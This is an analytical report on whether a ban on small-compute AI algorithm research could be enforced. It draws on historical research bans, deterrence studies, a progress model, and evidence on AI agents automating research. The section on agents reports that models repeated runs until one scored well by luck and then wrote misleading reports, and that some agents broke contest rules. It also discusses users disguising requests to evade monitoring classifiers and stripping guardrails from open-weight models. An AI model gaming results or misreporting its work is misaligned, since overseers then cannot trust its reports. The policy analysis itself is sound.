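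Martin Cline, a physician in Los Angeles, deliberately broke American research rules in July 1980 when he put recombinant DNA into two patients with a blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The rules applied to him abroad, and the press reported the experiments within months. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to many of his research proposals. These penalties depended on his having a job and public funding to lose, so a researcher who had already lost both because of a ban would have less to fear.

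Virologists held a similar pause in 2012. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. After a public outcry, 39 leading flu researchers agreed in January to stop such work for 60 days. They later extended the pause to a year while governments reviewed safety rules, and no violations are known.

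In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. These are experiments expected to make the viruses more harmful or more contagious. The government also asked researchers who already had grants for such work to pause it voluntarily. Of the 21 projects affected, ten later received exemptions. The government lifted the pause in December 2017.

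People still dispute whether everyone complied. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that paid for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its planned experiments on bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they didn't, and the NIH agreed, with conditions. In 2021 the NIH told Congress that in one experiment, mice infected with an altered virus had become sicker than those infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly. EcoHealth denied breaking the terms of its grant. The argument continued for years even though the NIH was paying for the work, had the grant proposal and knew the researchers' names.

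A funding ban can also push research beyond the government's reach. From 1980 the US government effectively refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, because its own rules required approval from a board that no longer existed. Private clinics carried on with money from patients and donors. A congressional agency concluded in 1988 that the government had lost its most direct way of influencing the research. Herzog and Parson (2016), in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, describe something similar in climate engineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Public funders avoided major commitments, and a few small experiments went ahead through some mix of private money, unclear rules and concealed intentions. Scher and colleagues want an AI research ban to start by restricting funding and publication, but AI companies already pay for most of the leading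 research.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, led the violation that most resembles small-compute research. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited starting a pregnancy with a genetically altered embryo, and scientists around the world overwhelmingly considered it irresponsible. With a team of about ten, He edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV. He forged an ethics approval and misled some of the doctors involved. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019.

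Several American scientists had known about the plan or the pregnancy. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, wrote to He in April 2018 that he disapproved, but remained an adviser to He's company. Some of the others urged He to stop. None of them raised a public alarm, including those outside the team who thought the work was wrong.

On 25 November 2018, *MIT Technology Review* reported on documents He Jiankui had posted in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He released videos about the twins on YouTube the same day and presented the work at a conference in Hong Kong three days later. He had already hired a publicist, so he clearly meant to announce the births himself. He wanted to be famous for the work, so he had to reveal it.

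A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison in 2019 and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It convicted him of practising medicine without a licence, because no criminal law covered the gene editing itself. China later passed such a law, which took effect in 2021.

The reaction seems to have discouraged imitators. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and no birth is known to have followed. The consensus against editing embryos may be weakening as investors begin to fund the research. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive said it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

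### What the test-ban negotiators left out

Governments can also decline to make a rule they could not enforce. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments on the ground could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a scientific calculation, and the Soviets also worried that inspectors would spy.

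The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Its three original members never tested in the atmosphere again, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union carried out more than a thousand underground tests after signing it, and kept improving their weapons.

An AI treaty could make the same compromise by limiting large training runs and leaving small-compute research legal. It would be a worse compromise, because better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit on training runs, whereas underground tests did not bring back the fallout that the nuclear treaty had stopped. Verification of nuclear tests also improved. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing a monitoring system, and in 1996 negotiators finished a treaty banning all tests. That treaty has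 still not entered into force, but in 2006 the system's stations detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than a kiloton. Even a small explosion shakes the ground, but an algorithm experiment on eight chips sends out no comparable signal.

The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention also narrowed their rule. A British draft covered research and provided for verification, but the final text does neither. Walker (2012) discusses the removal of research in *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped*. Vaccine and weapons development may involve many of the same experiments, so inspectors would have had to judge the purpose of the research. Biopreparat broke the convention by developing and producing weapons, but much of its early laboratory work might have been legal if labeled defensive.

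Countries spent six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The American ambassador, quoted by Dando and Whitby (2025), said that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". Daley adds that the talks also failed because of disagreements over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. AI companies would also object to inspections over commercial secrets, since code review would expose their most valuable methods.

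### Five features that affect enforcement

Five features help explain why some of these bans were easier to enforce than others: how many people the work needs, what special materials it needs, how commercially valuable it is, how widely scientists agree that it is wrong, and how visible the result is. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Research | People needed | Special materials | Commercial value | Agreement that it is wrong | Visibility of the result |
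|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | About 65,000 | Germs and fermenters, which also have civilian uses | Low | Strong abroad, but staff were told it was self-defence | Low, except after an accident |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Several thousand | Uranium and very large equipment | Low | Strong abroad | High only if Iraq tested a bomb |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A few per laboratory | Enzymes and bacterial strains | Uncertain | Strong support for a short pause | High, because researchers published |
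| Flu and coronavirus experiments | A few per laboratory | Live viruses and high-security laboratories | Low | Divided, but leading flu researchers accepted a pause | High, because researchers published |
| He Jiankui | About ten | Human embryos and a fertility clinic | Moderate | Very strong | High, because children were born |
| Small-compute AI research | One to five | A few widely sold chips | Very high | Divided | Low |

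A ban on small-compute AI research would be hard to enforce by all five criteria. Such research needs few people, but so did the experiments paused in 1974 and those of He Jiankui. Biopreparat employed many people and still wasn't exposed quickly, so the number of people probably matters less than what they know and whether they can safely talk.

Special materials gave inspectors their best physical evidence in Iraq. Daley cites arms control researchers Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare a missile silo, which is large, stays in one place and has one obvious use, with a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons. AI chips are even more versatile than fermenters. Repeating the H5N1 experiments would require a live virus and a sealed laboratory, while a small AI team needs hardware that the draft treaty lets anyone own.

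Commercial value may be the most worrying difference. When biologists accepted the 1974 pause, nobody was selling products made with recombinant DNA. By 1977 laboratories were racing to copy the insulin gene, and Cook-Deegan blames the San Francisco breach partly on competition. A method that halves the compute needed for a $100 million training run is worth about $50 million to the company that uses it. A ban would lower that value for honest companies, which couldn't use the method openly on a monitored cluster, but not for a government that wanted a military advantage.

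AI researchers also agree less about algorithm research than geneticists did about He's experiment. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most respondents put the risk lower, and they weren't asked whether research into better algorithms should be illegal. A researcher may fear superintelligence and still see nothing wrong with making a small model train faster. More researchers could quickly come to see such work as dangerous, but the size of the team and the hardware it needs probably wouldn't change as quickly.

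Researchers can keep the result of an AI experiment secret for as long as they like. Biologists usually publish because their careers depend on it, and He Jiankui could not have become famous for creating gene-edited babies if he had kept them secret. An AI researcher, however, can profit from a secret method by using it to build a better model and selling access to the model.

Six cases are too few to show which feature matters most. The bans that scientists obeyed had strong support from the people they restricted and covered work that researchers wanted to publish. A ban on small-compute AI research would currently have neither advantage.

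### Violations that nobody has found

Every violation described here came to light, so this history can't show how many others stayed secret. Most were exposed through events that might easily not have happened, such as Pasechnik's defection and Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The history also omits violations that have been hidden for 30 years and still are, which makes exposure look faster than it is.

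The absence of known violations during the 1974 pause is weak evidence for the same reason. While Western biologists were postponing certain experiments, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret weapons programme based on the same gene-splicing techniques. It is not publicly known whether Soviet scientists did any of the postponed experiments during the pause.

The pause also lasted only seven months. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments, and each had a 2% chance per year of breaking the pause. There would still be about a 31% chance of seven months passing without a violation. If the same rate continued for 20 years, about a third of the laboratories would break the ban at least once. A few months without violations is therefore weak evidence that a ban would hold for decades.

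Researchers find it easier to wait when they expect to start again soon. Herzog and Parson sort 12 historical moratoria by purpose. Some gave people time to assess a risk, some marked a position in a moral conflict, and some helped negotiators reach a deal. The recombinant DNA pause gave scientists time to assess a risk, and it ended when they had agreed on precautions. A halt to superintelligence research would have the same stated purpose, but nobody can say what precautions would be enough or when they would be ready. Cook-Deegan warns that "moratorium" can be a polite word for "a ban I don't want to call a ban". AI researchers who came to see a temporary halt that way would have less reason to be patient.

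This history still offers considerable support for a research ban. By 2018, thousands of biologists had the skills to edit an embryo, but only one team is known to have produced children from edited embryos. Thomas followed rules he thought were pointless. Flu researchers paused work on their most prominent topic for a year, though no law required it. Professional disapproval, the need for funding and the wish to publish restrained nearly everyone that outsiders could observe, at far less cost than inspections.

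Sceptics can point out that none of this stopped people determined to go ahead. The Soviet government expanded its programme after promising to end it, Cline went abroad, and He Jiankui forged a document. Both readings can be true because they describe different people. Social pressure works on a scientist who wants a normal career, but has much less effect on a government that can pay its scientists in secret and tell them they are defending their country.

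Exposure also usually came too late to prevent the result. Biopreparat had developed new weapons before Pasechnik reached Paris, Cline had treated his patients, and He's twins had been born. Iraq's nuclear programme is the exception, because a war interrupted it before it had produced a bomb. Inspectors could then destroy the magnets, which would have taken Iraq years to replace, but they could not destroy an algorithm that its inventors remember.

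## How much research would continue if few violators could be caught?

A ban could slow algorithmic progress a great deal even if the authorities almost never caught violators, because most AI research depends on support that is hard to get in secret. Researchers need salaries, investors, colleagues, conferences and journals. A company that wanted to continue would have to hide the work from its own lawyers, auditors and investors. Universities would stop training students in this research, so fewer new researchers would replace those who retired.

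Scher expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because violators could go to prison, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw. This is a guess without a survey or calculation behind it, and he says it depends on how credible enforcement is. If the same percentages applied evenly to researchers, 50 to 500 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies would carry on, as would 700 to 7,000 of the 70,000 people who attend the leading conferences. Biologists mostly obeyed their research pauses, but nobody has tried to ban research in a field as large and profitable as AI.

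### Does a small chance of being caught deter anyone?

Scher cites a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin on why people obey the law. In a later review, *Deterrence*, Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment. This research is a problem for a ban on small-compute research, where the chance of being caught is low.

Nagin relies mainly on five studies of imprisonment. In a randomised trial, the threat of imminent jail, even for a short time, gave people who owed court fines a strong incentive to pay. California's "three strikes" law, which threatens people who commit a third serious crime with 25 years or more in prison, reduced arrests by about 20% among those who already had two such convictions. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. The other two studies found no clear drop in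 offending when young people reached the age at which adult courts could punish them more heavily. Nagin infers that lengthening already long sentences deters few additional crimes, and possibly none.

Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, write that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that states consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. But according to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises Nagin's earlier review, even draconian punishment deters poorly when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught. At the illustrative leak rate of 1% per person a year, a team of five has a 14% chance of exposure over three years, and doubling the sentence would not change that chance.

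Most of this evidence concerns ordinary crime, and AI researchers usually have more to lose than car thieves. Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught matters so much partly because an arrest has informal consequences, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social and economic standing. These may be far worse than the legal penalty. An engineer earning $500,000 a year could lose that career after an arrest, even if the sentence was short.

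People who leave legal jobs to do secret research full-time also give up their salaries, publications and most of their colleagues, even if they are never caught. These certain losses are probably the best reason to expect a large effect from a ban that catches few people. They apply much less to someone who keeps a legal job and does the research in the evenings.

Companies respond differently from individuals. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. When governments used a single strategy, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and its results were inconsistent; new laws and punishments had no significant effect. A government that banned research would therefore be unwise to assume that AI companies would obey without regular checks.

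Deterrence may also fade. Apel reports in *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* that people know legal penalties only imperfectly but respond to changes in enforcement, especially when the rules affect them personally. AI researchers would follow the first prosecutions closely. They would presumably also notice if several years passed without a prosecution, and more of them might then violate the ban.

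### How fast would the remaining researchers progress?

Even if Scher's guess is right, a tenth of the effort may produce more than a tenth of the progress. Economists describe this relationship with an exponent called λ (lambda). If effort falls to a fraction *e* of its former level, the rate of progress falls to *e*^λ of its former level. Because efficiency gains multiply, the rate is the logarithm of the yearly gain. Starting from threefold a year, the time needed for a hundredfold gain in efficiency is

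t = ln 100 ÷ (ln 3 × *e*^λ) years.

At full effort, a hundredfold gain takes about 4 years. If the ban cuts effort to 10% and λ is 1, the rate of progress also falls to 10%, and the gain takes 42 years. If λ is 0.5, the rate falls only to 32%, and the gain takes 13 years. At 1% effort, the gain takes about 420 years if λ is 1 and 42 years if λ is 0.5. This is a simplified model rather than a forecast, but it shows that λ matters as much as the number of people who break the ban.

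λ is below 1 when researchers get in one another's way. Fifty teams looking for a better optimiser will repeat many of the same experiments, so stopping 45 of them loses less than nine-tenths of the discoveries. Whitfill and Wu include such a penalty for working in parallel in their model of AI research. Forecasters disagree about its size. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75, borrowed from research on the whole economy. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from about 0.4 for research labour and reduces this to 0.14 for research spending, since extra money buys less than a proportional amount of extra labour. The choice of measure therefore matters. A ban might cut spending by 99% but working hours by much less, if some people carried on without pay.

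The figure of 0.4 comes from *Estimating Idea Production*, by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024). Their best data was on Stockfish, a free chess program under continual development. They converted its gains in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computation, and compared these with the number of tests its developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. But they measured effort by tests, so the estimate may apply more to a loss of experiments than to a loss of people.

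Erdil and colleagues also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, with only one measurement of progress for each. Their central estimates of λ ranged from 1.3 to 2.1, and the 90% intervals ran from about 0.2 to 11. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help one another so much that progress falls faster than effort. At a λ of 1.4, a tenth of the effort would produce progress at only 4% of the former rate. The intervals are too wide to tell whether that happens.

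λ is hard to measure because research effort and results usually grow together. In the American productivity data that Erdil and colleagues examined, the two were so closely correlated that 67 yearly figures gave only about as much information about λ as three independent ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, so the models may fail with extremely large amounts of research labour. They may fail just as badly if 99% of the labour disappears.

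The simple model also leaves out the fact that improvements get harder to find as the easier ones run out, which favours a ban. Efficiency tripled each year while research effort was also growing quickly. Tadepalli cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.3- to 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues assume in a rough calculation that both staff and experimental compute tripled each year. By their figures, researchers have had to triple their effort after each threefold gain in efficiency to keep improving it at the same pace.

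If that continued, progress would slow even if governments only froze research effort at its present level. The time needed for a hundredfold gain would become

t = (100^λ − 1) ÷ (λ × ln 3 × *e*^λ) years.

| Effort that continues | λ | Hundredfold gain if ideas stay equally hard to find | Hundredfold gain if they get harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 4 years | 90 years |
| 100% | 0.5 | 4 years | 16 years |
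| 100% | 0.2 | 4 years | 7 years |
| 10% | 1 | 42 years | 900 years |
| 10% | 0.5 | 13 years | 52 years |
| 10% | 0.2 | 7 years | 11 years |
| 1% | 1 | 420 years | 9,000 years |
| 1% | 0.5 | 42 years | 160 years |
| 1% | 0.2 | 11 years | 17 years |

The longest times in the table are a poor basis for planning because they come from applying the equations far beyond any evidence. The shortest times are more useful, as a warning. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research effort, so a λ of 0.2 can't be ruled out. At that value, even a ban that removed 99% of the effort would delay a hundredfold gain by only about a decade. Such a delay could still be very valuable, but it would not protect the treaty's hardware limits for a generation.

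### Who would be left, and what would they work on?

Progress partly comes in jumps, although the model treats it as smooth. Stockfish improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Suppose unrestricted AI research produces one tenfold jump every five years on average, a figure invented for illustration. If effort fell to 10% and λ was 1, the average wait would be 50 years, but there would still be an 18% chance of a jump in the first ten years. If λ was 0.5, that chance would be 47%. A government that planned for the average wait could easily be unprepared for an earlier jump.

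Those who break the ban might also be unusually good at research, and they are likely to be committed to it if they risk prison for it. Suppose there are 1,000 researchers, and the best 50 produce half of all progress. If the ban left a random 100 at work, they would produce a tenth of the former total. If the 100 included 25 of the best, they would produce about 29%. With a λ of 1 and ideas staying equally hard to find, a hundredfold gain would then take about 14 years, instead of 42 with the random 100.

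Selection could also work in the opposite direction. The most capable researchers are well known, so governments can watch them more easily, and they can get the best legal jobs. Many of them are used to working with large clusters and skilled colleagues, and would get less done with eight chips and no one to correct their mistakes. No data shows which effect would be stronger.

A state that secretly sponsors the research can protect its scientists from most of the pressures that would discourage everyone else. It can pay them well, promise not to prosecute them, and let them share results with one another. If one government recruited 500 of the 5,000 technical staff at today's top companies, its programme would have a tenth of that workforce. Insiders might well expose a project that large, but a government could choose a much smaller one. Scher's 1% to 10% is a worldwide estimate, so a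 country worried about one particular rival could take little comfort from it.

The ban could also change what people work on. Barnett thinks strict limits on compute could push researchers towards methods that take less compute to discover and are most useful in systems that need little compute to train. These methods would do the most harm to a treaty based on counting chips. They may well exist, since today's AI systems need far more data to learn than people do, as Scher and colleagues point out. A secret team might therefore make slower progress overall, but with a larger share of that progress in the most dangerous direction. However, AI companies already have a strong financial reason to look for cheaper methods, and a handful of people in hiding would not necessarily find what thousands had missed.

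### Paying researchers to do something else

Governments can also make legal work more attractive. Scher and colleagues cite Project Overcast, a secret programme under which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a way of controlling researchers by paying them well. They also cite the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, as an example of using incentives alongside penalties.

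The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened the Center in Moscow in 1994. The Soviet collapse had left many weapons scientists with tiny or unpaid salaries, and Western governments feared that countries such as Iran or North Korea would recruit them. The Center paid them to do civilian research, usually part-time at the institutes where they already worked. Tens of thousands of scientists took part. Russia withdrew in 2015, and the Center moved to Kazakhstan.

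It is hard to judge how well the Center worked, because nobody can know how many of those scientists would have sold their skills without its grants. A similar programme for AI researchers would also miss the people a rival worries about most, because a government running a secret project would not let its researchers apply for foreign grants. An offer to resettle them abroad might reach some of them. Scher and colleagues point to a 1992 American law that set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had expertise in weapons or other advanced technology.

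Paying AI researchers would be expensive but possible. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, supporting 5,000 people would cost $1.5 billion a year, and supporting 70,000 would cost $21 billion. Many would not need the money, since the draft treaty allows AI work on medicine, robotics and other applications, which is also a reason to expect payments to achieve less than they did in Russia. A physicist who couldn't feed a family had an urgent reason to accept a grant, whereas an AI researcher who broke a ban might be acting out of curiosity, ambition or a belief that the ban was wrong. Interesting legal work might help more than a generous salary, but it would also keep researchers' skills fresh, so someone would have to check their work.

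### Would the ban stop only the people who obey it?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments can't reliably limit who builds powerful AI. The necessary knowledge is already widespread, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost. Malicious groups can ignore a licensing rule, and monitoring data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Enforcing the restrictions would therefore require increasingly draconian measures. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to misuse, so that safety doesn't depend on restricting access to AI.

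They were writing about limits on building AI in general, but their argument applies even more strongly to research that fits on one server. Supporters of a research ban can accept much of it. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They want to restrict research because better algorithms would otherwise keep making dangerous AI cheaper, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, and because even a ban that some people ignored would slow this.

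Scher and colleagues also doubt that resilience would be enough. They expect AI to make some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, easier to carry out than to stop. Even where defenders could eventually win, attackers might have the technology first. Governments could still prepare defences under a research ban, and any delay would give them more time.

The two sides disagree most about whether slowing progress is worthwhile if the wrong people continue. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would threaten everyone no matter who built it, so they would rather have a few slow violators than thousands of researchers working freely. Someone who thinks its makers could control it has more reason to care who builds it first. On that view, a ban that stopped 99% of the research could make the world more dangerous if a hostile government did the remaining 1%.

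## What changes when AI systems do the research?

Prison, stigma and a ruined career can deter human researchers but not AI systems. AI agents are models that can operate a computer for hours or days, writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. A secret team would also need fewer people if agents did most of the work.

### How much of this research can agents already do?

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company, which trains AI models, had two coding agents work on a version of the speedrun for two weeks in spring 2026. In this version, contestants compete to reach the target in the fewest training steps and may change only the optimiser and some related settings. One agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the other Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 H200-hours, and the Claude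 agent cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% reduction.

An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory. The work used about 42 chips on average, and eight chips could have done it in ten weeks. Assuming normal efficiency, a single run took around 2 × 10^18 FLOP, thousands of times less than the draft treaty's reporting threshold.

The agents still depended on people. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, sometimes to restart an agent or stop it breaking the contest rules. The Claude agent kept deciding it had finished and waiting for instructions. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but when the staff required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Part of the winning entry came from code that a human contestant had just posted, which the Claude agent found only because the staff had restarted the agent.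 A ban would have closed the public contest that supplied such ideas.

Prime Intellect ran a larger test without that help for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August, making 153 attempts with 18 models. Each agent had one server with eight H200s and no internet access. It started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the human record had fallen to 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in just under nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record.

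That is small-compute research by any definition, and the agent did it without colleagues or papers. But Fable 5's result was the best of several attempts, and the model's training data probably included much of the relevant literature. None of the 153 attempts produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect also cautions that methods found this way may not work in larger models.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had made a stricter comparison in July. As Prime Intellect recounts, METR ran six agents on the original speedrun, which measures time instead of steps, with a limit of five days and $10,000 each. It then compared their progress with the cost of human work. The result is an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. An agent is better value than a person only below that budget.

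METR estimated the cost of human progress from the answers of two experienced contestants, which implied about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then started its agents from a record set in March 2026, which people and other agents had already improved many times. An agent's horizon is the amount it can spend before it falls behind what a person would have gained for the same money. The two oldest models made no real progress, so their horizon was zero. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, which had gained about 1.3% by that point.

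The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people could gain 1% for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the best agents' ideas good enough to adopt, but described most of the changes as fiddling with settings.

METR's study also offers some evidence on whether talent can replace compute. The two contestants had set a combined 25 records, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips. One of them said the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR's agents spent 70% to 90% of their budgets on experiments, partly because METR gave them constant access to 32 H100s. At present, agents seem to make up for weaker judgement by running more tests, which is hard for anyone with only a few chips.

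The speedrun has a single score that an agent can check in minutes. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a broader task set by Epoch AI. Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, about 16 days on eight chips, to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Neither model had seen the human researchers' paper. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored well by luck, and then wrote misleading reports. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training still couldn't match it.

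This result matters more for a ban than the speedrun does, because a team with one server can probably achieve the most in post-training. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but also call progress exceptionally fast. The August contest supports their second point. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap to the human record, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5, which had helped beat human contestants only three months earlier.

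Companies already use agents for a lot of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, and they had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November agents could finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference. In *A-Train* (2026), also from November, a single agent designed both the learning algorithm and the code that runs it efficiently on the chips. The approach has not yet been extended to training spread over many machines.

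AI agents can already produce many of the small improvements that add up to steady progress, but there is no public evidence that they can make an advance as large as the Transformer. If large advances matter most, a secret project still needs at least one very good researcher.

### Which signs of a secret project would disappear?

Most of the ways to expose a small team depend on its members. Suppose one person with several AI agents replaces a team of five. At the illustrative leak rate of 1% per person a year, the chance that an insider exposes the project within three years falls from 14% to 3%. The only insider left is the researcher, so the 3% is the chance that he reports himself. He doesn't need to recruit, so an undercover officer is unlikely to meet him, and he has no colleagues to overhear or interview.

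Lists of experts would also become less useful. Scher argues that enforcement is easier because few people can advance the field, which leaves governments only thousands or tens of thousands to watch. An agent that supplies the missing skill would let many more people attempt the research. For now, expertise remains valuable because the user has to notice when the agent mistakes noise for a real effect or misreports its results.

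Publication monitoring would probably catch fewer people as well. Agents don't want credit for a discovery, although their owner may.

A project run by agents would use more computing power, however. In Prime Intellect's August test, each server ran only the experiments, while the model directing them ran elsewhere. Someone who wanted to keep everything private would need chips for both. The best open-weight models are very large. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they take up three terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take about 38 H100s, and eight more for experiments would bring the total to about 46.

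Such a cluster would cost about $1.4 million at 2025 prices and exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The researcher would be violating a hardware rule as well as the research ban, and the hardware violation would be much easier to prove in court. But 46 chips would be hard to find from outside, since even a site with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning. The limit also measures how fast chips calculate, whereas hosting a large model depends mostly on memory. If governments want the limit to restrict automated researchers, they may need to count memory too.

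Once someone has a model running, adding copies takes little extra computing power. The best attempt by Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the August test produced 2.2 million tokens (fragments of text) in 3.6 days, or about seven a second, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. A cluster of that size could generate many times more. Each copy would still need chips for its own experiments, so a person with eight chips could not get a hundred times as much research from a hundred copies.

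Agents also leave far more written records than people do. An agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so it has to keep notes to continue a long project. In the two-week experiment, the agents processed 23.9 billion tokens, including text they read repeatedly, and left logs of about 10,000 runs. Police would need a reason to search such a server, but if they seized it and the owner hadn't deleted the files, they could reconstruct the research almost hour by hour.

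### Could the companies that host AI models notice?

Most people use AI models on somebody else's computers, so the company running the model could check every request and answer for forbidden research. Scher proposes running classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) on users' requests, the model's replies and its use of tools such as code editors. If a classifier flagged a conversation about a new training method, the company could block it, suspend the account or alert the authorities.

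Many AI companies already screen conversations this way for other prohibited uses. To study how its own staff work, OpenAI has also sorted the text that their agents produced into types of AI research activity, using categories from Epoch AI that run from choosing a project to communicating the results. Its analysis could distinguish writing research code from monitoring a training run. A treaty would require a harder judgement, because permitted and forbidden projects both involve these activities. The classifier would have to recognise that a method was new and likely to improve AI in general.

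Users might also disguise a request as something harmless to get it past the classifier. Scher thinks companies could add AI research to their banned uses fairly easily, but would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that they were checking every conversation.

Restricting one model may move the work to another. In August 2026 OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research systems because of its possible hacking abilities. The computing power used for reinforcement-learning work on that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. If only the best hosted models were monitored, people doing banned research could similarly switch to other models.

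Payments could also help reveal banned research. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's heaviest users have run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. An unknown customer spending that much would attract attention, but the August contest cost far less, so a modest project could pass as ordinary programming.

Scher writes that automation makes enforcement harder in some ways and easier in others. AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find than people, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. But constantly monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than constantly monitoring a person. That is true of an agent working alone inside a company. It is less convincing for hosted models in general, because people use the same systems to discuss their health, families and politics. Automated screening that reveals only suspected violations would reduce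 the intrusion but not remove it.

### Why open-weight models are harder to control

None of this monitoring applies to a model that someone has downloaded and runs on private chips. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains, in the case of Kimi K3, that releasing a model's parameters lets other organisations host and modify it. The developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. Developers can train a model to refuse forbidden research, but users can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

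Open-weight models are now about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months between January and May on an index that combines many tests. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months, and a British government institute puts it at four to seven, according to Semafor.

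The August contest compared the two groups on algorithm research itself. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps, closing 52% of the gap to the human record, which put it just behind the second-best closed model. Using the same software for 24 hours, K3 cut 155 steps from the baseline, while Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the same company, cut only 50.

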